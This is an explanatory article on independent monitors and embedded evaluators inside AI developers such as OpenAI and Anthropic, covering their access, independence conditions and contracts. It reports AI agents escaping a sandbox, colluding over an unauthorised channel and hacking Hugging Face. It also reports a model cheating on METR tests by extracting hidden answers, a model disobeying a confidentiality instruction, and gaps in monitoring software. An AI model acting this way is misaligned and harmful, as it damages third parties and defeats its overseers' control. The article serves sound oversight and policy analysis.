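# Independent monitors with access to confidential records inside AI developers

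## What an independent monitor is and how AI developers came to admit them

An independent monitor of an AI developer is a person or body outside the company's chain of command who can read its internal records, checks how it handles safety, and reports the findings. The developers covered here are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

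Until recently, outsiders mostly checked AI developers' models remotely. The developer gave an outside group access to a new model, the group ran its tests, and a summary came out around the time of release. Then, in July 2026, a large group of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves, using software tools) broke out of an OpenAI test and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and by mid-November the two had named five organisations to do this. Much of the dispute since then has been about whether the public can rely on a monitor when the developer picks it and limits its access.

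### Monitors and the roles they resemble

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, acknowledges that a developer knows far more about its own training runs than any outsider can learn. But the developer may be unable to support a claim about those runs without revealing secrets. Apollo proposes that an outsider read the sensitive material and publish only the conclusion. This outsider must have access to material the public cannot see and be independent of the people whose work is under review. Several existing roles partly meet these requirements.

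| Role | Who appoints it | What it sees | Whom it tells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety staff | The developer, as employer | Most of the systems and colleagues their work touches | Their managers |
| External evaluator | The developer, usually for one model | The model through an interface, plus documents the developer selects | The developer, then the public once the developer has reviewed the text |
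| Auditor | The developer, often because a statute requires it | Evidence bearing on a stated rule or commitment | The developer, and anyone the statute names |
| Government inspector | The state | Whatever the law lets the agency demand | The agency |
| Monitor | The developer by contract, or a court | Internal records, and often staff | Depends on the terms: the developer, the public, a regulator or a judge |

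Internal safety staff still do much of the testing, Kumari reported in November 2026 in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds that outside assessment can complement this work but cannot replace it, because insiders know the systems best. But insiders are not free to publish over their employer's objection. OpenAI recently fired three employees who worked on safety, including one who had been the technical contact for outside investigators. The ostensible reason was improper sharing of information during an outside collaboration, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Whether or not the firings were justified, a company should not be able to fire an independent monitor.

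Auditors differ from monitors mainly in the standard they apply. An auditor gives an opinion on whether the developer meets a stated rule, so a developer can get a clean opinion by meeting a weak rule. Illinois will require third-party audits from January 2028, but Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* points out that the auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety plan, not whether the plan is any good. More ambitious audits have been proposed. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a framework with four levels of assurance, published in January 2026 by AVERI, an auditing organisation led by the former OpenAI policy lead Miles Brundage. The distinction between auditors and monitors is also less sharp than the table suggests. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026)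 proposes that evaluators inside a company should try to verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims, which is close to what an auditor does.

Government inspectors are the least developed of these categories so far, at least in the American states. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to file assessments of the risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months. According to Transformer, a single science adviser in the governor's emergency services office reviews the assessments, and neither the adviser nor the governor can compel a company to act on them. The adviser only reads what companies file, while an inspector in the usual sense could ask for the underlying documents.

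There are two main kinds of monitor. An embedded evaluator (OpenAI's term is "embedded assessor") works inside the developer under a contract with it. A court-ordered monitor gets its appointment and powers from a judgment, an injunction or a court-approved settlement. Most of the argument is about employee-level access, which means access to systems, documents and staff comparable to that of an employee doing similar work. A monitor's reporting line is the person or body to whom it may or must deliver findings. Escalation means taking an urgent or disputed finding higher, to the board or a regulator.

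Engineers also use "monitor" for software that watches AI agents at work and flags suspicious actions. "Monitoring system" is a clearer name for that software. A human monitor's tasks might include checking whether it works.

Not everyone who works inside a developer under such a contract fits the definition well. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI says the main audience for its findings will be OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, because an outsider who mainly helps the company's researchers do their jobs is useful but is at best a borderline monitor.

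### The confidential records and what each can show

OpenAI says it may give its assessors access to model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, and technical documentation, and may let them talk to the engineers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Monitors need different records to answer different questions, and a monitor with only some of the records can get a misleading picture.

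Checkpoints are saved copies of a model from successive points in its training. Comparing them lets a monitor see when a behaviour first appeared and whether it is growing. A tester with only the last checkpoint might see the behaviour but could not see it grow. Apollo Research and OpenAI have found a trend of this kind together, in which models can come to favour what the grader prefers over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning (training by reward) goes on. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) cites that result as groundwork for Apollo's current project.

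Training data and transcripts can help explain why the behaviour appeared. A transcript records one attempt at a task, often with the model's written reasoning, and a monitor can compare it with the reward the attempt earned. Suppose a model learned to pass coding tests by reading the hidden answers. If training rewarded that, the transcripts would include attempts where the model read the answers and was rewarded.

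Monitoring logs cover the period after training, when staff use the model inside the company, and show which actions the monitoring software flagged. They can't show much about actions the software never checked, so a log with no flags may mean good behaviour or poor coverage. To tell which, a monitor has to attack the software and see what gets through. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, reports in *Updates*, a dated list of its work, that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities.

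Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) shows how these technical records complement one another. It defines scheming narrowly as a model trying to subvert the mechanisms its developers use to align and control it, or those meant for its successors. Apollo thinks a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that it never happened during internal use, and that the model's reasoning would reveal it if it did. Transcripts and rewards help a monitor assess the claim about training, and logs help with the claim about internal use. Assessing the claim about reasoning requires the unedited reasoning text, and assessing the claim about tests requires the developer's results and enough access to run harder tests.

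The other records show what people at the developer knew, believed and decided. An incident file can establish when staff discovered a failure, what they thought had caused it, and whether they had seen it before. The dates matter because a developer may disclose a failure long after it happens. Transformer reports that an unreleased OpenAI model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private and posted them publicly on GitHub, and that the company disclosed this at least ten weeks later, after celebrating the same model's mathematics in the meantime. Risk assessments set out what the developer believes about a model and why, and records of release decisions show whether those beliefs affected what it did. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week first engagement that covers the company's tests of model behaviour. Information on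 how the test results feed into releases is planned only for a follow-on in 2027.

Staff messages are the most sensitive records and perhaps the most revealing, because people write down doubts in them that never reach a formal assessment. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of OpenAI's four assessors can read the company's internal Slack.

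### The older arrangement: METR and GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June 2026 METR published a summary of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, then a new OpenAI model. It is a good example of external evaluation, partly because METR was frank about the terms.

OpenAI gave METR access to the final checkpoint and a second version that METR calls "railfree", both through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before answering, and received a setup guide and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR's staff did not work inside the company or look through its systems.

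METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The attempt largely failed because Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours if it excluded the cheating attempts, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had provided.

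METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. Both sides understood informally that the review was only for trade secrets, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

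These terms were not unique to METR. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes sample clauses from the company's agreements with outside testers. One requires written approval before any publication. Another treats the outputs of unreleased models, and anything the tester discovers by using them, as OpenAI's confidential information. A third makes the agreement itself confidential. OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that no payment depends on the results. Readers of the published summary cannot check either claim, though both may well be true.

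METR also took some reassurance from Sol's misconduct. It was fairly blatant, and OpenAI's monitoring of internal use had caught incidents, which the company then shared. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch these, it would probably catch worse ones. But METR could only count incidents that the monitoring had caught and OpenAI had passed on. METR recognised that a later model might look better only because it had learned to evade the monitoring system, and called this "impossible to validate" without deep access to internal systems.

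### What tests of a finished model miss

About two weeks later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill attacked Hugging Face, a platform on which people share AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. According to Transformer, the agents ran on versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards and on a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says that around 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over an unauthorised channel, and that around 700 of them joined the attack. The agents ran code on Hugging Face's production servers, stole credentials and copied private code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

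thezvi's best guess, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, is that the agents were inside Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an unknown party. OpenAI worked out its own part sometime between 18 and 20 July and told the public on 21 July. The post also quotes the journalist Harry Booth, who wrote that OpenAI evaluated models on a separate system that it did not monitor by default. If so, the incidents that reassured METR in June came from the parts of the company where the monitoring software was switched on.

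Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a general argument from this. Some of the worst risks arise during internal deployment, when a developer uses its own models inside the company, often long before release. A model might run unauthorised copies of itself or tamper with its successor's training. Many risks also depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, such as whether monitoring covers every deployment and how staff respond to alarms. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) had warned in May that a model capable of both deception and detecting tests could behave well during a test and differently afterwards. METR reported that Sol did substantial reasoning about its test environment.

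Apollo has a stake in the conclusion, since it had spent the previous months preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But the reasoning predates Apollo's plan to do this work. In January 2025, METR published a piece on why testing before deployment is not an adequate framework for managing risk.

A more serious problem is that Apollo's headline claim, that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the incident because it arose much earlier in development, fits the unreleased model but fits Sol less well. METR had tested the final Sol in June, apparently including a version with the safeguards off, and had seen the cheating. But METR could not see that OpenAI would run hundreds of agents at once, in a test environment that leaked, with no one watching. For Sol, the argument about procedures is therefore much stronger than the argument about timing.

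Developers could fix the timing problem by sending checkpoints to outside testers sooner, and OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. But testers still can't find out through an interface which of a developer's systems go unwatched. A model's behaviour can also change a lot with its setting. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports OpenAI's finding that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran in the production ChatGPT setup. Someone who tests the finished product could therefore pass it in good faith and learn almost nothing about what the same model does in the laboratory.

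Tests of finished models are still useful for assessing dangers that come with release, such as help with biological weapons, because those dangers depend on what a member of the public could get from the product.

### From pledges to contracts

Developers had begun to give outsiders more access before July. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring systems. Both were small pilots. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI admitted outside investigators, who published their findings on 26 August.

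The pledges followed on 12 September, first from Anthropic and then from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who promised "employee-like access". At the end of the month the heads of several developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House that committed them to independent external auditors. Anthropic then named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, in the lead, and said it was discussing pilots with nonprofits.

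On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The engagements are narrow. Apollo has six people inside the company for four months, and Transluce has six weeks. METR will begin with misbehaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In the same week California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

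Critics immediately compared the November terms with the September promise. Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI approves the assessors' team members and chooses which staff they may speak to. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he regards as an evaluator's main job. OpenAI replied in a statement to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

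## The case for voluntary access under contract

OpenAI's reply to NPR summarizes the developers' position. They argue that nobody yet knows how to run an embedded evaluation well, so people have to try it before anyone can write sensible rules for it. Work can start this month under a contract, while a law takes years. They add that a developer needs a say in who comes in and what they take away, because its secrets are worth stealing, and that it should stay accountable for its models, because only it can fix them.

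Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law that requires embedded evaluators and does not defend voluntary contracts as a permanent arrangement. The strongest version of the case is therefore to use contracts now and later pass a law that draws on lessons from them. That is much easier to defend than permanent self-regulation, but it depends on the contracts being good enough to learn from.

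### What the developers promised

Amodei made the first promise on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argues for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He worried that AI had begun to help build its own successors. He also thought that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

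No company will slow down based only on a rival's promise, so Amodei's plan starts with verification. Each developer would give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access" to check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Companies in democracies would then coordinate, followed by governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other developers, and Amodei called on governments to require it of them.

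On the same day as the pledge, Sam Altman called giving evaluators employee-level access a good idea and said OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

The White House Accord of 29 September has more signatories but is less demanding. President Trump signed it with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits". Each company is to control and monitor its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, and bring in "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the same thing. An independent committee of the board is to receive reports from both the internal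 team and the outside assessor, and make sure the company fixes any problems.

None of the four layers mentions employee-level access or publication. The Accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. A developer could probably comply by hiring one auditor, showing it a modest set of documents and sending the report to the board. The signatories did accept that turning the steps into law over time might make sense.

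OpenAI published principles for third-party assessments in September. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* summarises them: developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing starts, and disclose methods and conflicts of interest. Assessors should control their findings, while developers may protect sensitive information. These last two principles will sometimes conflict, because the evidence for a finding may be sensitive. Agreeing on the scope in advance also gives the developer a say in which questions get asked.

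Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people in the loop, and some control over the general pace of development. In passages quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei writes that a federal law should mostly be a floor, with states free to go further, and that compliance should not protect a company from being sued. He also writes that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

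That is a large concession from someone who runs such a company. But an earlier draft bill from Anthropic, which leaked, would have left the states less power. It would have overridden significant parts of state law, according to the critic Nathan Calvin, whose complaints thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

### Why pilots might have to come first

The science of evaluation is immature. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very hard to learn much from a test about how a model behaves in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said the results get noisier as testers move from a single model to many agents working together.

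Cheating had distorted METR's measurements even before Sol. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), guidance that OpenAI published in May, notes that cheating roughly doubled METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4. A footnote leaves open how outsiders should evaluate claims about misalignment, the subject Apollo and METR are now studying inside OpenAI. If legislators had prescribed tests by law last spring, they would have had few established methods to copy.

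Holden Karnofsky made the general argument in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). He thought research alone might take decades to produce mature methods, and that premature rules could be badly designed and get in the way. He preferred companies to adopt rough practices early, notice what goes wrong and revise them. He suggested that critics focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their practices and whether they ever settle the open questions.

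Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. An evaluator in the lowest tier does narrow investigations and needs approval to publish, while METR, in the highest, has employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier, and Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after its current review. Whether evaluators move up is a fair test of the pilots. If they do, the pilots are working as Karnofsky hoped, but if they are still in the lowest tier in two years, the arrangements should not have been called pilots.

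Immature tests are a poor reason to put off rules about access. A legislature doesn't need to know how to measure deception to require that evaluators can read the logs and publish what they find. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September paper by researchers who want developers to start now, examines seven design questions, including how long assessments should last and what evaluators should disclose. The researchers think much remains to be settled, but they still recommend some minimum terms: continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear routes for escalation.

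A better argument for voluntary access is its speed. By 15 October, 33 days after Amodei's essay, six METR employees were working inside Anthropic. No legislature could have acted that quickly. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. The same essay called for mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), so even then he was not arguing against legislation.

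According to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California's governor signed two laws in September, one on standards for organisations that verify AI systems and one creating a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to make embedding compulsory. But neither law puts anyone inside a developer, and the audits that Illinois will require are still more than a year away. Binding duties therefore seem to take years to arrive, which is a reason both to sign contracts now and for legislators to begin before the pilots have finished.

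Voluntary arrangements have also exposed real faults. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how a team from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent product and combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent. The attack succeeded about half the time and could have let an intruder control the computer the agent was using. No statute compelled OpenAI to take part. However, OpenAI and the testers wanted the same thing, since a security hole in a product is embarrassing but usually takes little work to fix. A finding that a major training run has gone wrong could delay a developer by months, and the developer's interests would then be quite different from the testers'.

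### Trade secrets and security

In March 2025, Amodei said that some of the industry's secrets are a few lines of code worth $100 million, according to TechRider's *CEO-ul Anthropic susține că spioni din China încearcă să fure „secrete algoritmice"*. An evaluator could memorize a secret that short and leave with it, even if the final report were redacted.

Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Each evaluator with access to the weights is one more person whom a foreign intelligence service could bribe or hack. So even someone with no sympathy for the developers' profits should want few people to have access to them.

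The security risk of admitting evaluators is a reason to be careful about who comes in and what equipment they use, but not a reason to keep them all out. GovAI argues that embedding evaluators allows deeper assessment under stronger security controls, and METR's staff at Anthropic work on the company's hardware in its offices. Outsiders can read sensitive records more safely there than on their own laptops.

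The developers' more immediate worry is about each other. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work, and stopping evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. An engineer will be less frank with evaluators about a failed safeguard if a colleague is sitting in. If the ban on simultaneous work covered whole organisations, METR could not be at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and few groups have METR's skills. A ban on individuals, with a waiting period before they move to a rival, would deal with most of the risk and have fewer drawbacks.

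A harder problem, which no staffing rule can solve, is that the information a developer values most may also be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk, as another of Reuters' sources said. Suppose a new training method makes a model much better at long tasks but also more likely to deceive. The method is then both a trade secret and the cause of the danger. This conflict has already come up in practice, since Anthropic keeps its model architecture off limits even to METR. Secrecy can justify leaving the details of such a method out of a public report, but keeping them from the evaluator needs a stronger reason, because an evaluator who has not seen the method cannot say whether the danger comes from it.

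### Who answers for safety

The Accord states that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. This position has some merit, because the developer writes the training code and can stop a run at once. If an outside body had to approve the developer's decisions, staff might treat approval as the goal, and after an accident each side could blame the other. A monitor who only checks and reports leaves the responsibility with the developer.

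Jensen Huang goes furthest in this direction. *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that he called the fears of executives who want to slow down a "distraction" and said that AI companies should be accountable for any damage their rogue agents do. He still signed the Accord, including the clause on outside auditors, so he mainly objects to the alarm and the call for a slower pace. Nvidia sells the chips on which most of these models run, which gives him a reason to dislike delay but doesn't make him wrong.

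Liability depends on someone noticing the damage and tracing it, and OpenAI was slow to recognise even its own agents. When a model misbehaves only inside its developer's systems, there may be no victim who could sue. Compensation would not remedy the worst outcomes. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, which seems better than relying on liability alone.

Monitors might even make Huang's accountability work better. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, the libertarian Cato Institute argues that outside audits would help courts tell recklessness from an accident. Cato favours voluntary audits partly because developers can choose their own auditors without government licensing. But evidence from an auditor chosen this way would be less convincing in court.

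### Whether the promise can hold

The main objection to voluntary access is that whoever grants it can also narrow or withdraw it. Senator Elizabeth Warren, quoted in Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". The events of the autumn fell short of disaster, but they give the objection a good deal of support.

Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' sources said both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports. Anthropic's position had apparently softened by 8 October.

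OpenAI's November agreements fell short of Altman's pledge. In a footnote to its announcement, which Mother Jones quotes, the company concedes that METR's assessment will be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The announcement presented the agreements as support for OpenAI's commitments under the Accord. thezvi noticed that it did not mention Altman's stronger pledge, and suspects that OpenAI is retreating from it. If so, the Accord commitments have given the company a way to abandon that pledge.

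Anthropic has also changed a major commitment before, when the third version of its safety policy dropped a promise to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Calvin's list included this change. Amodei answered with a list of costly choices Anthropic had made, such as delaying its Mythos model and supporting California's SB 53. Both lists can be accurate, because a company may often act well at its own expense and still revise a promise when circumstances change. A promise to give a monitor access could be revised in the same way.

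This power can influence evaluators even when a developer doesn't use it. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but spent six. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. This is probably the most telling evidence on the question, because it comes from evaluators who had good reason to play it down.

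Developers can reasonably reply that going back on a public commitment would hurt them. In *Part 2*, Amodei says that when a candidate picks Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If embedding works the same way, a developer that threw out its evaluators would lose recruits and perhaps customers. Cato adds that federal regulators might punish a company for breaking a public promise, although the Accord's promise is so loose that it would be hard to break.

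Having several evaluators at once should further deter a developer from shutting one out, since those who remain can speak up. OpenAI says it will keep working with multiple third parties, according to ITPro, and Anthropic works with METR, SecureBio and Accenture's Faculty. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and practitioners asked developers to embed several organisations and let them say publicly where their conclusions differ.

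This reply is convincing about outright expulsion, which everyone would notice, but much less so about gradual cuts to access, which only people who know what the evaluator was supposed to see would notice. OpenAI's four assessors study separate subjects under different terms, so Transluce would not be able to tell that METR had received fewer logs than it needed. All four may also want another contract, which could discourage them from complaining.

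Anthropic and OpenAI made nearly the same promise on the same day. One gave METR access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, and the other agreed to a set of narrower projects. Public pressure was apparently enough to get evaluators into both companies, but it did not settle what they could do there. Developers could strengthen their reply by publishing the full terms of each contract, including how much notice they must give before ending it and whether the evaluator may say why it left.

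## The case for minimum conditions of independence

Publishing each contract would show outsiders what a developer had agreed to, but the terms could still be bad. Many evaluators and researchers welcome the contracts but want all of them to include certain terms, because they think access proves little without those terms.

A reader learns less from a favourable report if the developer can change the findings before publication. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that a developer's safeguards have a serious flaw, and that a good evaluator would find such a flaw four times in five. If the evaluator can publish whatever it finds, a clean report should lower the reader's estimate to about one in six. If the developer can turn half of the bad reports into clean ones, a clean report should lower the estimate only to about three in eight, although the evaluator did the same work with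 the same access. In practice the reader doesn't know how often the developer uses this power, so they can't do this calculation.

### The Forum's five conditions

On 18 September, six days after the pledges, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter with five minimum conditions. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency. They also include the chief executive of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff, so evaluators were partly asking for better terms for themselves, although most terms that protect evaluators also protect the people who read their evaluations.

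Under the condition on independence, a developer may not own or govern the organisation that evaluates it, do other significant business with it, or offer it any reward that depends on the findings. A developer that owned its evaluator could replace the evaluator's managers, and one that was a large client could take its other business elsewhere without mentioning the evaluation. Pay that depends on findings is the crudest of these influences and probably the easiest to detect, since someone has to agree to it. The hope of another contract is harder to deal with, since it can make an evaluator's income depend on its findings without any clause saying so. The letter also has no specific rule about investors who hold shares in both the evaluator and the developer, though its general duty to disclose conflicts should reveal such cases.

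The signatories want several organisations at each developer. These should differ in expertise and be free to report disagreements with the company's staff as well as with each other. This works best if at least two of them examine the same subject. If a developer gives each evaluator a separate subject, the evaluators cover more of its work but are not in a position to disagree with each other.

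Evaluators should be able to disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and to speak directly to the board. The developer would have a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The exception for intellectual property is the weak point. METR recently studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, and that METR said the redactions covered some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk. Such an analysis is commercially valuable, so Anthropic could probably defend the redaction under the Forum's rule. But METR could at least tell readers that material was missing. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, the evaluators had no right to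 disclose redactions on their own, and the company received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

Protection from retaliation covers lawsuits and loss of funding. GovAI suggests a contractual safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope. Security researchers already rely on similar promises when they report software flaws. Funding is harder to protect. The signatories want it to continue after an unflattering report but do not name anyone who would provide it.

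The last condition is that monitors have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. Altman had promised "employee-like" access without specifying what kind of employee, and a junior engineer may see very little. The signatories make an exception for sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

### GovAI's seven questions

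An evaluator could meet all five conditions and still spend its time on something unimportant. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which GovAI published three days after the letter, deals with the practical choices that the letter leaves open. Two of the eight researchers who wrote the paper had signed the letter.

| Question | Options | GovAI's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Any part of the developer's safety work | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on those agents, and model alignment |
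| How should they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents | All three, with the same access as staff who do similar work |
| How long should they stay? | A fixed period, until they finish, or continuously | Continuously |
| When should reviews happen? | At the developer's choice, on a schedule, after set events, or unannounced | Ongoing work, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
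| What terms should the parties agree on? | Access, security, independence and legal protection | All four, before work starts |
| What should the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, or the details | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Where should serious concerns go? | No set route, a senior safety employee, the board, or government | The employee, then the board, with a route to government added later |

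GovAI chose its three areas because they matter for the risks of internal deployment, because evaluators could start on them now, and because outsiders can hardly assess them without employee-level access.

To assess monitoring, an evaluator would check whether the software covers the activity that matters, whether it recognises misbehaviour, and whether someone reviews the flags in time. METR's pilot at Anthropic showed that this is feasible. METR found that what the software watched depended partly on which program the traffic seemed to come from, and that changing a single setting could hide an agent's traffic. Anthropic's monitoring also missed calls to subagents, which an agent starts to do part of its work. An outsider testing a copy of the system might never have found either problem, because the copy might not have had them.

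Limits on what agents can do matter when monitoring fails. They include sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain an agent), passwords, and rules about which websites an agent can visit. OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox in July through a vulnerable service for fetching software packages. Models from both Anthropic and Meta have reached the internet from test environments that staff had set up wrongly. An evaluator could tell a capable model to try to escape and see whether anyone noticed. To GovAI's knowledge, nobody has tried an embedded assessment of these controls. The controls are sensitive because a detailed account of a sandbox would also help anyone who wants to break it.

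Evaluators working on alignment would check whether a model pursues the goals its developer intends, both during and after training. Over one training run, OpenAI's o3 went from mentioning that it might be under evaluation in 2% of cases to doing so in over 20%. GovAI would also have evaluators interview researchers about whether current safety techniques will still work in three, six and twelve months. That is a good idea, because engineers often know that a method is about to fail long before a test shows it.

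The demand for continuous assessment follows from how quickly AI developers' systems change. METR's finding about subagents was soon out of date because Anthropic fixed the problem within a day of hearing about it, but an update could introduce a new gap just as quickly. A short visit also makes it hard to check repairs. OpenAI told METR and Redwood Research that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but CNA reported that the two groups had not verified the fixes. An evaluator who was still there could check them by trying the attacks again.

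Continuous work is expensive, and evaluators may grow friendly with the people they sit beside. GovAI proposes that colleagues who do not work at the developer periodically review the findings. It also cites two American precedents for permanent inspection. The nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at every power plant, and no slaughterhouse may process animals for human food without a federal inspector present. These examples show that permanent inspection is practical, but they are less helpful as models for a contract because the inspectors work for the state and the plant can't dismiss them.

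### How an evaluator could test a claim

GovAI describes areas to examine, while Apollo Research starts from the developer's own safety claims. Under Apollo's principles of 30 September, the evaluator would test those claims and report on them publicly.

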